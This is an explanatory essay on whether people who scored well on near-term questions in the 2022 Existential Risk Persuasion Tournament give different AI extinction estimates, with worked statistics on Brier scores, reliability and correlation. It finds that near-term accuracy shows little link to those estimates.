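# Do people who forecast AI progress accurately give different estimates of AI extinction risk?

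## Near-term accuracy, extinction estimates and how the two are compared

An AI extinction estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given date, usually 2100. Researchers gather these estimates in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and some prominent people in the field announce theirs publicly, often calling the number P(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described the term as suddenly mainstream and quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, whose figure was above 10%.

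Estimates vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, attributed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with the 2% chance that experts gave to an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The experts' estimate is lower even though it includes outcomes short of extinction, since an AI-caused catastrophe was defined as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years.

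One way to choose between such numbers is to see what people who have forecast well so far think about extinction. The best-known attempt uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, so called because they had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Everyone could give a probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the domain experts on AI and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

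Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two camps argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's views.

Events will not show in time whose extinction estimates are better, because a forecast about 2100 resolves in 2100. If extinction happens, hardly anyone will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would be only weak evidence. Someone who gave extinction a 3% chance gave survival 97%, and someone who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%, so survival would favour the second person by a factor of only 1.03. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly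 have a debatable connection to the risk. Near-term accuracy, meaning how well a person's forecasts scored on questions whose answers are already known, can be measured rigorously, but its relevance to extinction is uncertain.

### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ruth gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year, and Omar gives 40%. If the system passes, Ruth scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Omar scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it fails, Ruth scores 0.49 and Omar scores 0.16. A score on one question is weak evidence of how accurate either of them is, so researchers average scores over many questions.

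The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero only when q equals p.

Raw averages mislead because the first term depends on the question and not on the forecaster. Someone who knows an event's true probability still averages 0.25 if that probability is 50%, but about 0.02 if it is 2%, so a participant who answered only the easy questions would look very accurate. Standardizing corrects for this. For each question, the researcher takes the difference between a person's score and the average score of everyone who answered, then divides it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores on that question.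 If the average on Ruth and Omar's question was 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, Ruth's 0.09 is 1.4 standard deviations better than average and Omar's 0.36 is 0.4 worse. For scale, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts a comparison sample of educated members of the public 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

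Even after standardizing, Brier scores hardly distinguish one small probability from another. If independent events each have a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% every time is wrong by a factor of ten, but is expected to score only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, worse per question than one who says 1%. It would take around 2,000 such questions for the average gap between the two to reach twice its standard error, and the XPT has 38 resolved questions. A good near-term score is therefore mostly evidence of skill with middling probabilities, whereas the two camps' median extinction estimates are both small. Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds where they could practise on probabilities below 1%.

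### Comparing extinction estimates

Extinction estimates also need careful handling because they span several orders of magnitude. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of XPT participants gave estimates from roughly one in a million to 37%. The mean of such estimates mostly reflects the few highest. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 5.1%, about fifty times what the other nine believe.

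Medians describe a group well, but relating each person's estimate to their accuracy requires a scale, and raw percentages are a poor one. In percentage points, 0.1% and 1% are almost the same and 40% and 50% are far apart, even though 1% is ten times the risk of 0.1%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using log odds, which for a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In base 10, 0.1% becomes −3.0, 1% becomes −2.0, 10% becomes −0.95 and 50% becomes 0, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as the step from 1% to 10%. Averaging the ten estimates above in log odds and converting back gives 0.2%, so the outlier still affects the result but no longer dominates it.

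The log odds of a zero estimate are minus infinity, so an analyst who uses log odds must either drop those seven people or assign them an arbitrary small number. Ranks avoid this problem. The analyst ranks participants by their extinction estimates and again by accuracy, then checks whether the two rankings are similar.

Another reason to prefer ranks is that the size of a small stated probability depends heavily on how the question is asked. If the wording inflates or deflates everyone's numbers together, their order may still be informative. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, in the XPT report, the public's answers about extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker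 among tournament participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems plausible, but an effect much weaker than six orders of magnitude could still be large. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview, published by Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

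### Camps and individuals

People who cite the XPT often confuse the question of which camp was more accurate with the question of whether accurate individuals, regardless of camp, gave different extinction estimates from inaccurate ones.

Comparing superforecasters with experts can give a different answer from comparing accurate and inaccurate forecasters within each group. The superforecasters gave lower extinction estimates than the experts. If they had also scored far better, accuracy would be associated with low estimates across all participants, even if the best and worst forecasters within each group agreed about extinction. That association would come entirely from the difference between the groups, which differ in much besides accuracy. Comparing group averages can also miss a relationship within the groups, because two groups with equal average scores may each contain accurate forecasters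 whose extinction estimates differ from those of the inaccurate ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the camps were nearly identical in accuracy on the resolved questions, and that individuals' accuracy had essentially no correlation with their risk estimates. The first finding undercuts the argument for trusting the superforecasters on extinction on the grounds that they forecast better in this tournament. Only the second bears on whether to give more weight to accurate individuals, whichever camp they belong to.

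### What a correlation would have to rest on

Suppose a dataset did show a clear link, such as accurate forecasters giving higher extinction estimates. That would be a reason to raise one's own estimate only if accuracy is a stable trait that carries over both from short horizons to long ones and from questions about what AI can do to questions about the harm it will cause.

Superforecasters have a long record of good short-range forecasts on geopolitics and economics, which is hard to attribute to luck, but a single tournament with a few dozen questions is a noisy test. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander, who ran a yearly forecasting contest, cautioned that finishing near the very top in one year owes a lot to luck and that doing well two years running is a better sign. Noise can also hide a real link between accuracy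 and extinction estimates. The observed correlation shrinks with the square root of the accuracy score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between people. With a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.19, even if the extinction estimates contained no noise.

Forecasting skill may also be stable within a subject without extending to AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI as the anomaly among forecasting topics because the top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year, and it did. One miss at 5% would prove nothing, but repeated underestimates suggest that a good general forecasting record is weak evidence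 of a good record on AI.

People who forecast accurately in the near term may also do better over longer periods, because their habits, such as starting from base rates and revising when the evidence changes, ought to help at any distance. Hardly anyone has been able to test this. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from their track record, partly because they were stated too vaguely to judge. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small group of experts to rank research questions for AI forecasting, and the validation of partly unresolved forecasts was among the highest priorities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still list a lack of resolved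 forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

The XPT should eventually help, since its organizers plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Until then, some researchers use intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other forecasters' answers, as a stand-in.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people search more freely for confirming evidence when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. More charitably, these participants may hold a coherent view in which little unusual happens before 2030 and a great deal happens afterwards. In either case, if worried and unworried people make much the same short-run forecasts, they will get much the same scores, and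 we cannot use those scores to determine which of them is right about 2100.

Most resolved questions about AI concern capability, such as a benchmark score or a medal in a mathematics competition. Being right about these should arguably affect a forecaster's risk estimate, because how dangerous AI becomes depends partly on how quickly it improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of over 10% of humanity, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who correctly foresaw rapid progress therefore has reason to give a higher estimate.

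Those grounds are limited, because much of the disagreement about extinction is not about capability. After the XPT, the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their opposed views. The concerned group put AI risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. Each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on the topic. Karger told Rodriguez that the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The researchers also searched for short-term questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the groups. The best question they found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap by 2030.

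The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they do not represent forecasters in general, and Karger acknowledged that the two groups may have interpreted the same definition of powerful AI differently. Still, they had ample time to look for a question about AI capabilities that divided them, and they did not find a good one. Their disagreement seems to come from other sources. XPT participants with low estimates often cited the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and benchmark results provide no evidence about that. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that an AI extinction estimate depends partly on a general view of how fragile civilization is, and forecasting AI benchmarks correctly does not test that view.

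## Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score participants' accuracy and compare it with their estimates of extinction risk. It published the results that September as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Fewer than half of the 38 questions were about AI, and the rest covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

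Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so some forecasts were for dates almost three years away. The common deadline also avoids a problem in most tournaments, where people who forecast later have an easier job. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) studied 326 volunteers in a competition run by a US intelligence research agency. Questions stayed open for 68 days on average, and volunteers chose which to answer and when, so the researchers had to adjust for timing and difficulty.

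### Putting different questions on one scale

The Brier score works for questions about whether something will happen, but several resolved XPT questions were about a quantity, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Forecasters often answer these with percentiles. For example, a 95th percentile of $6 means a 95% chance that the price will be $6 or less. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) scores such answers by the distance between each percentile and the outcome, with a larger penalty when the outcome is extreme relative to the forecast. In the usual version of this rule, a forecaster who gives q as the percentile τ (0.5 for the median, 0.95 for the 95th percentile) loses τ(x − q) points if the outcome x is above q and (1 − τ)(q − x) points if it is below.

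In 2024 the hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. A forecaster who gave one of these figures as their 50th percentile would lose 1.50 or 2.00 points, respectively. A forecaster whose 95th percentile was $6 would lose 0.95 × 1.50, or 1.43 points, because they were almost sure that the price would be lower. One whose 5th percentile was $3 would lose only 0.05 × 4.50, or 0.23 points, although $3 is further from the actual price.

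Scores based on dollars per kilogram can't sensibly be averaged with scores based on squared probabilities. Standardizing the scores on each question before averaging solves this, and the institute reports its XPT results in standard deviations. One extreme answer to a question about a quantity can still inflate the standard deviation and make the other forecasters' scores look similar. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later paper from the same institute, explains that its researchers often trim or cap extreme values before calculating the mean and standard deviation.

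Surprises also have a large effect on Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 events and one happens, the expected number. That event adds 0.90 to their total, and the other 19 together add 0.05. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* calls this skew undesirable in a measure of individual skill and uses a transformed score that reduces it. With only 38 questions, a few surprises can determine much of the ranking.

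### Results for the two camps

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were nearly equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant. If two groups of 80 and 89 people were equally skilled, they would differ by more than 0.30 standard deviations by chance 5% of the time.

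The mix of subjects probably contributed to the tie. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, but the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both. The experts were therefore more accurate on AI benchmarks and less accurate on climate technology. For example, direct air capture plants removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

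XPT participants were far more accurate than the public, but individually they were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who usually expects little change will do well on such questions without knowing much about the subject. The scores clearly distinguish XPT participants from the public, but they may not distinguish participants from one another.

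The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. This gain was more than five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The size of the gain suggests that many individual errors were in different directions, since errors that everyone shares do not cancel in a median.

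### Results for individuals

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The medians did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. The correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute's summary of the study does not list the correlation coefficients. It also gives no separate figure for AI extinction and no breakdown by camp or question subject, so the calculations below use a correlation of roughly zero.

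Several risks gave the same result, but the results for nuclear war and pandemics add little independent evidence about AI. Every correlation uses the same accuracy scores, so luck in those scores affects all of them. People's estimates for the different risks are also correlated with each other.

The result is easier to interpret because the two camps were almost equally accurate. Their accuracy differs by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and the median risk estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts are about half a standard deviation apart on the log-odds scale. For two camps of equal size, the difference between them produces a correlation equal to the product of these two gaps divided by four, or about 0.02. A near-zero correlation across all participants therefore means that the correlations within the camps also average out to nearly zero. Accurate superforecasters could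 still have been more worried than other superforecasters, and accurate experts less worried than other experts, with the two patterns cancelling out.

### What a near-zero correlation rules out

Even if accuracy and extinction estimates were unrelated, a sample of 169 people would rarely give a correlation of exactly zero. The standard error is about 1/√168, or 0.077, so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.15. A study of this size has an 80% chance of finding a correlation that differs significantly from zero only if the true correlation is about 0.21 or larger.

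These figures assume that all 169 participants count. In fact, a participant can contribute only by answering both the extinction question and some of the resolved ones. If 100 people did so, the margin would be 0.20, and the correlation would have to reach 0.28 for an 80% chance of detection. Within one camp, the margin would be at least 0.21 and the detectable correlation about 0.3. (Published accounts disagree about whether the XPT had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse, but this hardly affects the calculation.)

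Even a correlation of 0.15 could mean a large difference in extinction estimates, because the estimates vary so widely. The middle 90% of non-zero estimates range from one in a million to 37%. If the non-zero estimates follow a rough bell curve in base-10 log odds, their standard deviation is about 1.75. The average person in the most accurate quarter is about 2.54 standard deviations more accurate than the average person in the least accurate quarter. With a correlation of 0.15, their extinction estimates would differ by 0.15 × 2.54 × 1.75 = 0.67 in log odds, or a factor of 4.6. If people in the least accurate quarter typically said 0.5%, those in the most accurate quarter would typically say about 2.3%. For comparison, the median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight.

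Comparing quartile medians is no more sensitive. Each quartile has about 42 people, and under the same rough assumptions, two medians would need to differ by a factor of about nine to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The XPT could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasters, though it could have detected a very large one.

### Luck in the accuracy scores

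A person's actual score depends on chance as well as skill, but the calculations so far have left out chance. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) adds this chance variation to the two terms of the expected Brier score.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows how large the chance part can be when comparing two people. Suppose one forecaster says q, another says r, and the outcome x is 1 or 0. The difference between their Brier scores is

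(q − x)² − (r − x)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2x).

If two people forecast q and r on a question, the gap between their scores has only two possible values, one for each outcome, and these are 2|q − r| apart. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore at most half that distance, or |q − r|. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, then over N independent questions the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most δ/√N.

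Suppose that Ruth's probabilities are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and Omar's by 20, and that their errors are independent. Ruth's expected score is better by 0.2² − 0.1², or 0.03. Their forecasts typically differ by √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, so over 38 questions, luck can give the difference between their average scores a standard deviation as large as 0.036. At that level, Omar would beat Ruth about one time in five. Over 199 questions, Omar would beat Ruth only about 3% of the time.

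Real contests are often closer than this. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. The winner had an average score of 0.298 and led by 0.002. Giving every result the same probability would have scored 0.333. If the leading players' forecasts typically differed by even 5 percentage points, luck alone could produce a gap three times the winning margin.

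With enough questions, researchers can measure stable differences between forecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time" in a geopolitical tournament where 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The XPT had about a fifth as many resolved questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that sufficiently reliable scores may require 100 or more questions, but *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) includes a forecaster in its correlations after only 10 in a season. That may be enough to find a strong relationship in a large sample, but it does not make each person's score reliable.

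Extinction estimates contain noise as well, since the same person might give 1% one month and 3% the next. The formula for how noise shrinks a correlation then needs both reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of extinction estimates).

The institute's summary does not report the reliability of the accuracy measure or the extinction estimates, so the values used here are illustrative. If the reliabilities are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for extinction estimates, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.14 (0.30 × √0.21). With 169 participants, the chance of detecting a correlation that small is below 50%. Raising it to 80% would require more than 400 participants.

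The table shows how the result depends on the reliability of the accuracy scores, with the reliability of the extinction estimates held at 0.7. The last column gives the largest true correlation, positive or negative, compatible with an observed correlation of zero.

| Assumed reliability of accuracy scores | How a true correlation of 0.30 would appear | Chance of detecting it with 169 people | Largest true correlation compatible with zero |
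|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 64% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 84% | 0.20 |

The null result is evidence against a strong link, because even with the lowest reliability in the table, the study would have detected a true correlation of 0.5 about 85% of the time. A correlation of that size would account for a quarter of the variation in extinction estimates (0.5²), and one of 0.3 would account for 9%. Near-term accuracy on these subjects is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement about extinction.

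Measures of forecasting accuracy will become more reliable as more questions resolve. If all questions measure skill equally well, multiplying their number by k raises a reliability of R to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). A reliability of 0.3 with 38 questions would rise to 0.46 with 76 questions and 0.53 with 100. The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and includes questions on global temperature, deaths in public health emergencies and the share of people in the labour force.

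### Shared outcomes and mixed subjects

More participants would not remove all of the uncertainty, because everyone in the tournament faced the same 38 outcomes. As *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* points out, the effects of luck on contestants' scores are highly correlated. People with similar views gain or lose together when an outcome is due to chance. The margin of 0.15 accounts for chance in the selection of participants, but not for the possibility of different outcomes.

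AI and climate technology surprised forecasters in opposite directions. If participants with high AI extinction estimates also expected slightly faster progress in every technology, they would have scored better on the AI benchmarks and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. The overall correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates could then be near zero, even if the two were linked within each subject. If green hydrogen had become cheap, the same forecasts would have produced a positive correlation. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI did not make extreme short-range forecasts, so any such effect was probably modest, but it could still be enough to hide a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2.

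The pooled score is also only an indirect measure of skill at forecasting AI. Someone who forecast the price of hydrogen well may have no insight into machine learning. Suppose overall skill in the tournament has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at forecasting AI, and is otherwise unrelated to extinction estimates. A correlation of 0.30 between AI forecasting skill and extinction estimates would then shrink to 0.15 in the pooled data, even if every score were perfectly reliable. With the illustrative reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it would fall to about 0.07, and a study of 169 people would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it.

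## The tournament's AI questions taken alone

Scoring participants only on AI questions would exclude unrelated topics, such as the price of hydrogen, from the measure of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute has published each group's probabilities for four AI outcomes, and the experts did better on all four.

Three of the outcomes were scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table gives the probability each camp assigned to what happened.

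| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On MMLU, the experts' forecast of 25% would have a Brier score of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, and the superforecasters' 7.2% would have a score of (0.072 − 1)² = 0.86. Across all four outcomes, the averages are 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but both did much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time, who would have scored 0.25.

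The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes are closely related, because general improvements in language models helped with all four. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong about all of them. If the four outcomes amount to a single piece of evidence, it favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

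### From camps to individuals

The AI experts also gave the higher extinction estimates, but this does not mean that more accurate individuals give higher estimates, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, experts and superforecasters form two camps of equal size, and each person has an AI score on which higher is better. Within each camp, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the extinction estimates in base-10 log odds. The experts' average score is 1 higher than the superforecasters'. Their average extinction estimate is 0.9 higher, which is about the gap between the real medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Within each camp, AI scores and extinction estimates are unrelated, so superforecasters who did well on AI are on average no more worried than those who did badly.

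Now suppose a researcher pools everyone. The experts' averages are 0.5 above the overall average for accuracy and 0.45 above it for extinction estimates, and the superforecasters' averages are below by the same amounts. The covariance between the two measures is therefore 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.225. The variance of each measure is 1 from differences inside the camps plus a contribution from the gap between them, which is 0.25 for accuracy and 0.2025 for extinction estimates. The correlation is

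0.225 / √(1.25 × 1.2025) = 0.18.

With 169 participants, a correlation of 0.18 would be statistically significant, even though in this example it comes entirely from the difference between the camps. Real extinction estimates probably vary more than the example assumes. If their standard deviation were 1.75, roughly that of the XPT's non-zero estimates, the pooled correlation would be 0.11.

Pooling the camps can reverse the sign of the correlation. If accurate people in both camps were slightly less worried than their colleagues, with a correlation of −0.15 inside each camp, the pooled correlation in the original example would become +0.06. To avoid this, the researcher can subtract the camp's average from each person's score and extinction estimate before calculating the correlation. This gives zero in the original example and −0.15 in the second.

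The comparison between camps may still matter to someone deciding which camp to trust. Perhaps the experts are more accurate and more worried because they understand AI better. But two camps allow only one comparison, and differences in profession, training or forecasting habits could explain the experts' higher extinction estimates just as well.

### Evidence about individuals

There appears to be no published correlation between individual participants' scores on the AI questions and their AI extinction estimates. The institute's near-zero correlation is for all 38 questions together, including the AI questions. Someone could probably calculate the correlation for the AI questions alone from the tournament's raw data, which is linked in a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

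There may be too few AI experts for the result to mean much. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only nine of them forecast when an advanced AI system would exist, and only five forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Around 30 superforecasters answered each question. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, a correlation would have to exceed 0.67 among nine experts, or 0.34 among 33 superforecasters, to be statistically significant.

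Some indirect evidence suggests that an individual forecaster's accuracy on the AI questions is only weakly related to their estimate of extinction risk. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI, so the two groups probably got similar scores. However, the indicators covered more than benchmarks, and forecasters who roughly agree can still give quite different probabilities to an extreme result.

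For example, suppose one person expects an AI system to score 60 on a test and another expects 65, and both describe their uncertainty using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. These forecasts are similar, but the first person gives a 1.9% chance to a score of 85 or more and the second gives 4.8%, about two and a half times as much. If the system then scores 85, their Brier scores for that event are 0.96 and 0.91. This small difference favours the person who expected more progress, and would do so each time on several similar questions.

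### How reliable is a score on four questions?

A ranking of individuals by their accuracy on these four outcomes would depend heavily on luck. The Spearman-Brown formula, which describes how adding questions affects reliability, gives a score on k questions a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between people's scores on different questions.

An r of 0.05 means that people who do well on one question do only slightly better than average on another. This value is an assumption, because the institute's summary does not report the real figure. Low values are plausible for forecasting because chance plays a large part in any single outcome. The formula gives 0.20/1.15, or 0.17, for four questions and 1.90/2.85, or 0.67, for 38 questions.

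A reliability of 0.17 means that we should expect someone who scored two standard deviations above the mean on these four questions to score only about a third of a standard deviation above it on four similar ones.

The XPT has other resolved AI questions besides these four, including some on indicators of progress other than benchmarks. Fewer than half of the 38 questions were about AI, so there are at most 18 AI questions in total. The next table shows the reliability of scores on 4, 18 and 38 questions under different assumptions about r.

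| Assumed correlation between questions | 4 questions | 18 questions | 38 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

An AI-only score, based on four questions, is more relevant than the 38-question score but much noisier. If AI forecasting skill had a true correlation of 0.30 with extinction estimates, and those estimates had a reliability of 0.7, the four-question score would correlate with them at only about 0.10. A study of 169 people would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting that correlation. An 80% chance would require around 700 people.

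When results are scarce, other information about a forecaster can be more useful than their record. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that, in one competition, psychometric traits helped predict who would do well while few results were available, and past performance became the stronger predictor only as results accumulated.

The correlation among the AI questions could also be much higher than 0.05. If people who expected fast progress did well on all four, r might be 0.5, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.80. But reliability only shows that a score measures something stable about a person, and here that might be enthusiasm about AI rather than skill at forecasting it.

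### When every outcome is faster than expected

All four outcomes happened sooner than most participants expected. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p receives a Brier score of (1 − p)², where lower is better. Ranking people by accuracy on one such event is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely they said it was. Anyone who answered 100% to every question about rapid AI progress would have received a perfect score.

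A few AI milestones reached in a row can make the worse of two forecasters look far better. Suppose each proposed milestone has a 30% chance of being reached. Ruth studies each one carefully and forecasts 30%, while Omar thinks AI always moves fast and forecasts 60% for everything. If four milestones in a row are reached, Omar's average Brier score is 0.16 and Ruth's is 0.49, where lower is better. Over a long series in which 30% of the milestones are reached, Ruth would average 0.21 and Omar 0.30.

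Scoring the benchmark questions as quantities would not solve the problem. A forecaster whose percentiles are all below the outcome loses points in proportion to the distance, so raising every percentile improves the score until some pass the outcome. When nearly everyone's forecasts are too low, the people with the highest forecasts usually score best.

This matters because people who expect fast progress may give higher extinction estimates whether or not they are skilled forecasters. According to one XPT team's summary, which Hadshar quotes, members who gave higher probabilities to an AI catastrophe pointed to the field's rapid development. Similarly, the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk more than quadruples when they assume AGI arrives by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

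Suppose people's expectations about the speed of AI progress correlate at 0.3 with their extinction estimates and at 0.8 with their scores on the four questions. If nothing else connects the scores with the estimates, the correlation between them will be 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If progress on all four questions had been slower than expected, the same people, with the same beliefs and skill, could have produced a correlation of −0.24.

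The real effect may be smaller. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants did not make extreme short-run forecasts, so fast AI progress may have given them only a slight advantage.

### Credit for expecting fast progress

One reply is that people who expected in 2022 that AI would progress quickly were right about something important, and had reasons for expecting it. XPT teams arguing for short timelines said, among other things, that recent progress had been faster than predicted, and that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from training larger models on more data, might continue to hold. If a forecaster weighed that evidence well, it would be unfair to dismiss their success as optimism.

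The reply is stronger because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and the superforecasters kept doing so. People who keep underestimating progress after several such surprises are failing to learn from them, which shows a lack of skill, not just bad luck.

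How much credit the successful forecasters deserve depends on how many unskilled people made the same forecasts. Suppose that 20% of participants are skilled at forecasting AI, and that fast progress was expected by 60% of the skilled participants and, out of general enthusiasm, by 30% of the others. One third of the people who expected fast progress would then be skilled (0.12 out of 0.36). Learning that someone was right about the speed of AI would raise the probability that they are skilled from 20% to 33%, which is meaningful evidence but far from proof.

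Deferring to the people who predicted fast AI progress also risks counting the same evidence twice. Anyone can now see how fast AI has progressed and revise their own extinction estimate. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% quadrupled, for instance, it would be about 1.5%, half the AI experts' 3%. Someone who has already made such a revision has reason to go further only if the successful forecasters also seem to be better judges of what fast progress would lead to, and predicting an Olympiad medal is weak evidence of that.

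Questions on which enthusiasts can score badly would help separate forecasting skill from enthusiasm about AI. Some XPT questions that resolve in 2030 may do this, such as those on computer research spending and on the share of US output from software and information services. Someone who predicted the benchmark scores accurately might still overestimate how quickly AI would change the economy.

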